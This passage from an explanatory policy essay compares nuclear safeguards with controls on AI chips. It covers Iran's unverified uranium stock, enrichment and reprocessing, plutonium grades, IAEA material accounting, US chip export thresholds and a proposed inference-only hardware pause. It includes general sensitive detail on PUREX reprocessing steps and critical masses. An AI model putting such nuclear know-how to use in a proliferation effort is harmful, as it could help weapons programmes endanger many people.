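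The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 it agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, but it terminated that agreement in November. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials have said the country is no longer enriching uranium. Inspectors have had no way to check. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and the IAEA asked to visit. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a war that diplomats had not ended by December.

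Since then inspectors have worked only at Bushehr. In its report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA could not give the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or of the 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, and could not rule out diversion. Grossi had said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched stock remained near the Isfahan plant. The agency aims to detect a diversion within a month, but by December it had lacked continuous knowledge of more than ten significant quantities for almost 18 months.

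Governments disagree about who is responsible for the lack of inspections at Iran's damaged sites. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, cites the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council that same month. Iran, Russia and China replied in November that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Safeguards require a state to reveal where its plants are, which is easier to accept if the state does not expect them to be attacked.

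A settlement looked distant at the end of the year. In November Iran ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). On 1 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged Washington to consider letting Iran keep a limited enrichment capacity (The National, *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres*, 2026). President Donald Trump, meanwhile, said that he no longer needed a deal and that the naval blockade was enough (summarised in CBS News, *Live Updates*).

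Until 2025, inspectors knew the size and enrichment level of Iran's declared uranium stock as it grew. Other governments therefore had warning, but they could not agree on a response that stopped the growth. That record does not prove that enrichment cannot be controlled, as is sometimes claimed. The 2025 bombing removed much of Iran's known capacity to enrich, but inspectors lost track of the uranium on which most of the enrichment work had already been done.

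### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

The Trump administration demands that Iran enrich no uranium but has become more willing to accept enrichment elsewhere. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, describe the two policies as contradictory. After Trump met the South Korean president in October 2025, the White House announced support for a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which earlier administrations had opposed.

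A month later, American and Saudi officials previewed a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after the section of American law that requires it. Earlier talks had failed partly because Saudi Arabia insisted on being able to enrich at home. By July 2026 Trump had approved the new agreement. Its text was not yet officially public, but Mintz and Sharp saw signs that it would at least leave open the possibility of Saudi enrichment. An executive order of May 2025 calls for at least 19 more 123 agreements by the end of 2028, on top of the 26 in force. Mintz and Sharp fear that negotiators will relax their position on enrichment to meet this deadline.

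A supporter of the policy could answer that the countries differ, even though they would use the same kind of machine. South Korea is an American ally, accepts the additional protocol and has more than 20 power reactors to fuel. A domestic plant would also protect it if foreign supplies were interrupted. But South Korea has relied on foreign enrichment to run those reactors for decades, and a plant large enough to supply 20 large reactors could produce about 465 significant quantities a year. Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet, so it has even less immediate need for a plant.

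An enrichment plant can also outlast the trust on which it was permitted, because it can operate for decades. The United States helped to start Iran's nuclear programme in the 1950s, when Iran was an ally. If more countries build plants, governments will have to rely less on countries being unable to enrich uranium and more on continuously measuring what each plant is doing.

### Smaller plants are harder to see

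Enrichment has already become harder to notice once, when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. The diffusion plants of the Cold War, which pumped hexafluoride through porous barriers, used about 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, while modern centrifuges use 40 to 50. At that rate, the 5,360 SWU for one significant quantity would take about 240,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what two dozen American homes use in a year. A secret plant with poorer machines would use more, but anyone searching for unusual power consumption could still easily miss it.

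Satellites can still detect construction, but they may not show what it is for. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, identified a tunnel complex that Iran was building unusually fast between two nuclear sites. The institute could not tell the complex's purpose but would not rule out a nuclear use, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026).

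Laser enrichment could shrink the plant further. The operator tunes a laser so that atoms or molecules containing uranium-235 absorb its light while those containing uranium-238 mostly do not, then separates those that absorbed it. The best-known version is Silex, an Australian process that uses uranium hexafluoride, and many of its details are secret. Laser enrichment's commercial history gives some reason to doubt that it will spread quickly. Acton recounts that the United States Enrichment Corporation abandoned the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and gave up on Silex in 2003 as too expensive. General Electric acquired the rights to Silex in 2006. American regulators licensed a commercial plant in 2012, but nobody built it. Global Laser Enrichment, the company now developing the process, applied in 2025 to build a plant in Kentucky, and regulators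 accepted the application for detailed review.

Acton worries that one profitable plant would show other countries that the method works and encourage them to develop their own. He also asks whether any technical barrier would stop a laser plant from producing highly enriched uranium, and how well IAEA safeguards would work there. Inspectors have missed laser enrichment before, on a small scale. In 2000, scientists at a South Korean government institute used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%, and inspectors learned of it only when the government declared the experiments in 2004. A bomb needs more than 100,000 times as much material, and a plant on that scale would be much harder to hide than a laboratory bench. How much harder is uncertain, because no commercial laser plant exists yet.

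### Results on the five tests

| Test | Result for enrichment |
|---|---|
| Distinctness | Partial. The plant differs from a mine or a reactor, but the same centrifuges serve both purposes. |
| Countability | Strong where inspectors have access. Inspectors can weigh the uranium and measure its level. |
| Dispensability | Good for most individual countries, which can import the service. Poor for the world as a whole. |
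| Meaningful threshold | Good for the material, since no bomb is possible below about 5.4%. Weak for the effort, since most of the work comes before that point. |
| Warning time | About a year under the limits of 2015. Days or weeks with a large stock at 60% and centrifuges ready to use it. |

Governments have more influence over warning time than over anything else in the table, if inspectors can get in to check the agreed limits.

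## Reprocessing, and the failed hope of making plutonium harmless

A state without centrifuges can still get bomb material from its reactors' spent fuel if it has a plant to extract the plutonium. A large power reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which at 1% plutonium contains around 200 kg of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities. In 1946 a group of American officials and scientists hoped to make bomb material unusable in weapons by blending it with other isotopes, so that countries could safely use it in power stations. Blending works for uranium but not for plutonium, so governments have had to concentrate on the plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel.

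### How a plant extracts plutonium

The plutonium-239 that forms from uranium-238 in a reactor can also absorb neutrons. An atom that absorbs one will probably split, but sometimes it keeps the neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Further captures produce plutonium-241 and plutonium-242, so the mixture depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Weapons programmes remove the fuel early, when nearly all the plutonium is still plutonium-239. Power companies leave it in for years to get as much heat as possible from each tonne.

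While the plutonium remains in the spent fuel, radiation from the fission products helps protect it from theft. Ten years after discharge, a person standing a metre from an unshielded fuel assembly would still receive a fatal dose in well under an hour. A typical assembly is about four metres long, weighs more than half a tonne and contains around 5 kg of plutonium, so a thief would need two for one significant quantity. The protection fades long before the plutonium decays, because most of the penetrating radiation from ten-year-old fuel comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, compared with 24,000 years for plutonium-239.

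The standard method is PUREX, short for plutonium uranium reduction extraction. Remotely operated machines behind thick concrete chop up the fuel rods and dissolve the fuel in hot nitric acid. Operators then mix the acid with an oily solvent, tributyl phosphate in a kerosene-like liquid. When left to stand, the two liquids separate as oil and vinegar do. Uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, and nearly all the fission products stay in the acid. Operators then add a chemical that gives electrons to the plutonium, so that it no longer dissolves well in the solvent and passes into fresh acid, while the uranium stays in the solvent. They repeat the extraction to purify both products and usually turn the plutonium into an oxide powder.

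Separated plutonium gives off little penetrating radiation, so workers can handle it through gloves in a sealed box. 8 kg of it fits into a few cans. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn it into weapon parts in weeks instead of months.

The United States published the chemistry of reprocessing in the 1950s, so a newcomer's main difficulty is building and running a shielded plant. Specialists disagree about how hard that is. In 1977 engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory sketched a small, crude plant that they thought a country could build in four to six months. The General Accounting Office, which audits for the US Congress, doubted that a country with little industry could do it so quickly and in secret. Chopping up spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind, although emissions from large commercial plants can hide a small source.

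### Most reactors run without it

Most power reactors need enriched uranium but not separated plutonium. The United States, Canada, Sweden, Finland and South Korea all run power reactors and store the spent fuel without reprocessing it. If every reprocessing plant closed, almost all the world's reactors could keep running on fresh uranium. Reprocessing therefore passes the dispensability test for the world as a whole, but enrichment does not.

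France, the main exception, recycles plutonium as mixed oxide fuel in some of its ordinary reactors. This saves some uranium and reduces dependence on imports, but the plutonium is expensive to extract and handle. The stronger argument for reprocessing has always been that it would supply fast breeders, which are reactors designed to produce more plutonium than they consume. A country with many breeders would need far less uranium, but it would have to reprocess spent fuel. Few countries have built breeders, and none relies on them for much of its electricity.

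Britain separated plutonium for decades, partly because it expected to use it in breeder reactors, which it never built on a commercial scale. When it closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022, it had about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium in store, or roughly 17,500 significant quantities. In January 2025 the government decided to turn the stock into a stable waste form and bury it.

### The 1946 plan to own the dangerous steps

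*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published in March 1946, was the first serious attempt to decide which nuclear activities countries could safely run themselves. Dean Acheson, a senior official in the department, chaired the committee that produced it, and David Lilienthal led the committee's consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The consultants first considered the most popular idea of the time, a treaty banning atomic bombs and enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Much of the work was the same for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its material. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant would require 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job, and an agency that only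 inspected would soon fail to recognise new methods of cheating. The consultants' main objection was political. Countries that suspected one another would each have a reason to cheat first, and inspectors could not remove that suspicion.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own and operate everything the report considered dangerous. Because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, anyone else's mine or reactor would be a "red light", whatever its owner planned to do with the product. The plan thus used law to create a clear distinction that the technology did not provide. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a plutonium reactor belonged to the Authority, not whether its purpose was peaceful or military.

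An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of three problems for a bomb-maker: getting the raw materials, producing the fissile material or making the weapon. The lists in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* were roughly these:

| Dangerous, for the Authority alone | Safe, open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
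| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on denatured material, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

The 1946 plan drew the line between safe and dangerous activities much further from the bomb than governments do today. To count as safe, a power reactor had to use up its fissile material without making more. Almost all of today's power reactors make plutonium, so the plan would have put them under international ownership. The consultants expected about half of all nuclear electricity to come from the Authority's own dangerous reactors, which would also have to make the material for the safe ones. They warned that the line "will not stay fixed" as technology changed.

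Denatured material was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element that made it a poor explosive but left it usable in a reactor. Chemical processing could not separate the isotopes, so a country that seized the material in a safe power reactor would need an isotope separation plant. The consultants thought the country might take two or three years to make a few bombs.

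Newspaper readers could easily conclude that science had made atomic fuel harmless. On 9 April, less than two weeks after publication, the State Department released a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A country would need one to three years to remove the denaturant if it had to build the plant first, but only months if it already had one. They also admitted that some denatured materials would still explode, though much less powerfully.

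The United States took a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, including the destruction of the American ones, and the talks ended in deadlock. As a result, nobody has tried international ownership on the scale that the consultants proposed.

### Why blending works for uranium and not for plutonium

Denatured uranium is now called low-enriched uranium. The denaturant is uranium-238, an isotope that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

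Plutonium has no counterpart to the 5.4% line for uranium, because even plutonium-240, the obvious denaturant, can sustain a chain reaction with the fast neutrons found in a bomb. A bare sphere of pure plutonium-240 would reach critical mass at around 40 kg, compared with about 10 kg for plutonium-239, and every blend of the two falls between those figures. The critical mass is about 13 kg for the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. A bomb needs less because it compresses the metal and surrounds it with a material that reflects neutrons.

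Plutonium-240 makes a bomb less reliable. Its atoms sometimes split without being hit, and each gram releases about a thousand neutrons a second as a result. In 6 kg of plutonium, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, this produces one neutron roughly every three microseconds if 6% of the mass is plutonium-240, and one about every 0.7 microseconds if 24% is. A plutonium bomb uses explosives to squeeze the metal, which can sustain a chain reaction several microseconds before it is fully compressed. A stray neutron during those microseconds can start the reaction too early, and the bomb then blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split.

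The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) puts the minimum yield of a simple first-generation bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium at one or a few kilotons, even if the chain reaction starts too early, at the worst possible moment. A one-kiloton bomb would destroy an area with about a third of the radius of that destroyed at Hiroshima. Experienced weapon states could design bombs that avoid this problem and get normal yields. Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off more heat and radiation, but the department considers this a nuisance for bomb-makers, not a serious barrier. The only mixture it considers unusable is nearly pure plutonium-238, which generates too much heat.

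The same document contains the best evidence for the other side. Every state that has built plutonium weapons chose weapons-grade material, and in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. Designers clearly prefer the purer material when they can get it, but we can't infer from this what a government would do if its power stations were its only source of plutonium.

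### What the United States tested in 1962

Arguments over whether reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons have often centered on a single explosion in Nevada. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the United States successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, with a yield below 20 kilotons. The government declassified that fact in 1977 but has never released the plutonium-240 content. In 1962, American officials called plutonium reactor-grade if it contained more than 7% plutonium-240. They now reserve the term for 19% or more and call the range in between fuel-grade. The department has not said which definition it was using.

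Sceptics therefore suspect that the device contained fuel-grade plutonium. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, put the share of plutonium-240 at only 12%, citing an unnamed source. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, has published a figure that implies 13 to 14%. Jones (2013) reviews these claims in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?*, written for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, and argues that the true figure was very likely 20 to 23%.

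Jones reconstructs where the plutonium could have come from. In October 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its Hanford site for 11 kg of plutonium with 20% plutonium-240. The fuel had to stay in the reactor much longer than usual, and it kept swelling and rupturing. Hanford abandoned the effort in 1959 after making about 10 kg at 15%. The United States then turned to Britain, whose military reactors mainly made weapons-grade plutonium but were also testing fuel for future power stations. By mid-1962 the most heavily used pieces of that fuel could have supplied kilograms of plutonium at 20 to 23%. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1993 that the test used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 share available. Since the United States already had plutonium at 15%, it would have had no reason to ask Britain for a lower share.

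The reconstruction is more convincing than an unnamed source, but it depends on Mark's memory of a test three decades earlier and on Britain having supplied the best it had. Even if Jones is right, the plutonium from today's power reactors is further from weapons-grade than the plutonium used in that test. He estimates that it is equivalent to more than 30% plutonium-240, and no government is known to have tested such material. Jones replies that the American government based its conclusion on all its test data and calculations, as well as on the 1962 explosion. Outsiders cannot check those data, although the physics of the minimum yield supports the same conclusion.

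Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "usable". An army may reject a weapon whose yield could be anywhere between one and 20 kilotons, while a government that only wants to threaten a city might accept it. Safeguards have to cover both cases, so the IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to all grades of plutonium and exempts only material with more than 80% plutonium-238. Like those who hoped to make plutonium harmless, AI developers hope to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging its useful abilities.

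### India's peaceful reactor

India avoided the problem of plutonium-240 by using a research reactor. Canada supplied the reactor, later called CIRUS, in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised both governments that it would use them only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement provided for IAEA inspections. CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts, about 1% of a large power reactor's. Such a reactor makes close to a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so CIRUS could produce up to about 10 kg a year. Its operators could also remove the fuel early enough to keep the plutonium weapons-grade. In 1964 India opened its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, which used the published PUREX chemistry.

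On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied having broken its promise. The claim sounded less strange then than it does now, because both superpowers had studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas. But a nuclear device built for excavation can also be used as a bomb, and Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. India had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had not joined it.

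India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and the dispute was about what counted as peaceful. A ban on reprocessing would have been easier to judge, because the only question would have been whether India had a plant at Trombay. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and by treating reprocessing technology much more cautiously. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and called for an international study of other ways to run the fuel cycle.

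### Sixty-six countries look for a technical fix

That study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, lasted from October 1977 to February 1980. In *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, Skjoldebrand, the IAEA official who coordinated the agency's technical contributions, counts 66 participating countries, 134 working-group meetings and about 25,000 pages of report material. The participants agreed in advance that the results would not bind them.

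Participants in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) examined several ways of making plutonium harder to misuse, including leaving it mixed with uranium, denaturing it, and adding radioactive material ("spiking") so that nobody could handle it without shielding. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the evaluation found technical measures had a powerful influence on the risk of theft but "only a limited influence" on the risk of proliferation. A thief would still need a shielded chemical plant to remove the uranium or radioactive material, but a state that reprocesses its own fuel already has one.

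The evaluation ranked safeguards above technical measures and found still more potential in institutional arrangements, such as multinational plants and international storage of plutonium. This partly revived the 1946 idea of shared ownership, applying it to a few sensitive plants and stocks.

Each side emphasized the findings that suited it. The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) concluded that Europe had been right to keep open the option of recycling plutonium and that the American search for radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to succeed. Hanrahan stressed that disposing of spent fuel without reprocessing was realistic and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. The *INFCE Status Report* (1979), an internal American assessment of gains and losses, listed similar findings as gains. Its losses included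 "grossly exaggerated" forecasts of nuclear growth and a text that came close to calling all fuel cycles equal.

The complaint about the forecasts proved justified. The evaluation projected that the non-communist world would have 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the whole world had about 350 gigawatts that year. Uranium stayed plentiful and cheap, which removed most of the economic case for breeders and therefore much of the expected need for reprocessing.

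### Material unaccounted for

Where a country does reprocess, inspectors begin with a material balance, the same bookkeeping that they use for enrichment:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,900 kg and has 580 kg left at the end. The balance is 20 kg short. Somebody may have stolen the missing plutonium, it may be stuck in pipes or lost in waste, or the measurements may be wrong. Reactor owners calculate the plutonium in their spent fuel rather than measuring it directly, so the first good measurement comes only after the plant has dissolved the fuel. An equivalent balance for AI would compare the computing a cluster could have done against the computing its operator declared.

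The IAEA's standard expected uncertainty for a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1% of the amount processed. At a plant separating about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The uncertainty is a standard deviation, so differences of that size often arise by chance. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or some 260 kg. An operator who took one significant quantity over the year would remove only 0.1% of the plutonium.

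Balancing the material accounts every month reduces the uncertainty of each balance to about 7 kg, but a loss would still have to be around 22 kg to be reliably detected within a month. An instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still read high in July, so its errors add up over the year instead of cancelling out.

Real plants have lost track of larger amounts without any sign of diversion. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, about 3% of the total. It later reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. At the British Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, into a sealed concrete room. The plutonium never left the building, but the leak continued for months before staff found it in April 2005.

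### Rokkasho

Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA knew that a material balance would not be enough, so it planned other measures while the plant was under construction. Inspectors checked pipes and tanks against the drawings before radiation made them inaccessible. Sensors record the level, density and temperature of the solutions in many of the tanks, so inspectors can see whether liquid has moved at an unexpected time. Cameras and radiation detectors cover other routes by which plutonium could leave. An on-site laboratory, shared with the Japanese authorities, analyses samples without the delay of sending them to Austria. The plan calls for inspectors to be present around the clock during operation.

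The plant also mixes its plutonium with an equal amount of uranium before turning it into powder, so its final product is never pure plutonium oxide. This protects more against theft than against misuse by the Japanese state, which is consistent with the conclusions of the fuel cycle evaluation.

These measures make a secret diversion much harder, because the operator would have to deceive several independent systems at once. They do not reduce the 80 kg to less than one significant quantity, and they cannot stop a government from expelling the inspectors and keeping the plant. At full output, Rokkasho would separate almost three significant quantities a day.

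So far the problem is mostly hypothetical, because the plant is unfinished. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, ran tests with real spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 and separated about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium, but then had trouble turning the liquid waste into glass. Stricter safety rules after the Fukushima accident of 2011 caused further delay. In August 2024 the company postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027. Japan has run its reactors throughout without a full-scale reprocessing plant of its own. It already owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2024, most of it in Britain and France, and since 2018 its policy has been to reprocess only as much as its reactors can use.

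### Results on the five tests

Reprocessing is harder to measure than enrichment but easier to do without. In a country that has no reprocessing plant, inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies and look for signs that somebody is building a plant.

| Test | Result for reprocessing |
|---|---|
| Distinctness | Partial. A shielded chemical plant differs from a mine or a reactor, but it can separate plutonium for fuel or for bombs. |
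| Countability | Good for intact spent fuel. Weak at a large plant, where the normal uncertainty can reach ten significant quantities a year. |
| Dispensability | Strong, for individual countries and for the world, unless breeders become common. |
| Meaningful threshold | Weak between grades of plutonium, since almost any mixture can explode. Clear between plutonium inside spent fuel and separated plutonium. |
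| Warning time | One to three weeks for separated plutonium. One to three months for spent fuel if a plant is ready, and longer if the state has to build one. |

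## AI chips: can hardware for running models be kept apart from hardware for training them?

Most power reactors run without a reprocessing plant, so governments can restrict reprocessing without restricting nuclear electricity. The closest equivalent in AI would be a chip that runs existing models but can't train new ones. Nearly all the accelerators in today's data centres can do both. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best training chips out of China by limiting what exported chips can do. In October 2026 a group of researchers went much further, proposing to replace the world's AI chips with ones that can only run models.

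### What each job demands of the hardware

Four properties of an accelerator matter here: how fast it calculates, how much memory it has, how fast it reads that memory (its memory bandwidth) and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

Training needs 6 FLOP per weight for each token. The prediction takes 2, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error takes the other 4. The chips have to store the resulting corrections and a running record of earlier ones along with the weights, commonly at about 16 bytes per weight in total. A model with 400 billion weights then fills 6.4 terabytes, the entire memory of 80 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. The links between chips also matter because every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. At two bytes per weight,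 the corrections come to 800 gigabytes per step, and a long run can have a million steps.

Inference has two phases. In prompt processing, or prefill, all of the user's input tokens are available at the start, so the chip can read each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. This keeps its arithmetic units busy, much as training does. In token generation, or decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token.

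The difference is large. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator introduced in 2022, can do 989 trillion FLOP per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second:

989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 FLOP per byte read

Generating a token for one user takes 2 FLOP per weight. If each weight takes up two bytes, that is only 1 FLOP per byte, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Serving 30 users together raises this to about 10%, because the chip can use each weight 30 times after reading it once. But each conversation also needs its own memory, which limits how many users can share a chip. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that arithmetic units typically run at single-digit percentages of capacity during token generation.

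A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of accelerator, can handle training and both phases of inference because all three consist mostly of the same operation, multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs are also programmable, so an owner can train a model on a cluster one month and serve customers from it the next. The drawback of this flexibility is that arithmetic units sit idle during token generation.

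### Chip companies are separating the two phases of inference

That idle capacity has become expensive, because newer models often generate tens of thousands of tokens per request. Between December 2025 and July 2026, chip companies made several deals to run prompt processing and token generation on different hardware. AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, an article in a technology newsletter, describes them:

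| Partners | Prompt processing | Token generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Groq | Nvidia GPUs | Groq chips |
| AMD and Cerebras | AMD GPUs | Cerebras chips |
| Amazon Web Services and Cerebras | Amazon's Trainium chips | Cerebras chips |
| Intel (demonstration) | Nvidia GPUs | SambaNova chips |

Groq's chips keep a model's weights in fast memory on the chip. This memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over a rack of chips. AI Central calls Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq an acquisition. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes it as a licence, and says that Groq's cloud service continues independently and that the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission are examining the deal. AMD and Cerebras claim that their combined hardware produces five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras chips alone.

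These deals don't separate training from inference, because in all of them the hardware for prompt processing can also train models. Amazon built Trainium for training, and Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* describes prompt processing as a new purpose for a chip that had struggled in its old one. A service that reads ten prompt tokens for every token it writes does about 91% of its arithmetic in prompt processing, so data centres that only ran existing models would still have a commercial reason to buy chips that can do a lot of arithmetic. Cerebras's chips for token generation can train models too.

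### Export limits and the H20

American export rules try to separate training chips from other chips by their technical specifications. The first version, in October 2022, restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then offered China the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, calls those sales a failure of timing, because they were legal until the government tightened the rule.

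In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on links and relied on two other measures:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in mm²

A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on the first measure. Lower limits applied to densely built chips, to stop buyers from combining many small ones instead. A chip avoided all these limits if it scored below 2,400 and had a density below 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

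Neither measure includes memory. The last two rows of this table are calculations. One gives the highest speed at which a chip could generate text for a single user from a 70-gigabyte model. The other gives the number of chips needed to finish a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 65 days if each chip sustains 40% of its top speed.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP per second (16-bit) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
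| Total processing performance | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 3.35 TB | 4.0 TB | 4.8 TB |
| Links to other chips, per second | 900 GB | 900 GB | 900 GB |
| Tokens per second, one user | 48 | 57 | 69 |
| Chips for the training run | 16,000 | 108,000 | 16,000 |

The H20 does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100 but can generate text faster. The rule worked fairly well as an attempt to allow inference while hindering training. But ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls the chip a significant gap in the controls, because inference was becoming more important to China's AI capacity. An H20 can also contribute to training by generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

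In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, this time because of its memory and link speeds. It reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue. A January 2026 rule allows officials to approve chips case by case if they score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second.

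A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described the H200 as "nine times higher than export controls", which fits the limit of 1,600 that had applied to densely built chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as China was expected to make that year. Permission has not necessarily led to sales. Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter ending in October 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

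The score limits of 2,400, 4,800 and 21,000 mark differences of degree between chips, not of kind. They resemble the tonnage limits in the naval treaties, except that one government sets them alone and has changed them several times in four years. A manufacturer can also design a chip to fit just under any published limit, as Nvidia did twice.

### A pause built into the hardware

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As these became plentiful, governments would phase out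 the old chips. Nobody would train new frontier models for about ten years, but customers could keep using the existing ones.

The plan relies on a very concentrated supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in their op-ed *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (also published in English in Mint). Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

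Inspections would be more useful at plants that do advanced packaging or make high-bandwidth memory than at logic factories. Advanced packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Nearly all the output of these plants is for AI, while logic factories mostly make chips for phones and computers. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips.

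The concentration of chip production has not prevented leaks. The Institute for Progress says that TSMC has helped make more than three million advanced AI dies, the pieces of silicon that become chips, for Chinese firms, sometimes in breach of American rules. A ban on making training-capable chips anywhere would be easier to monitor than a ban on selling them to one country, since inspectors would not have to trace the final buyer. But China would have to accept the ban, because it makes some of its own AI chips.

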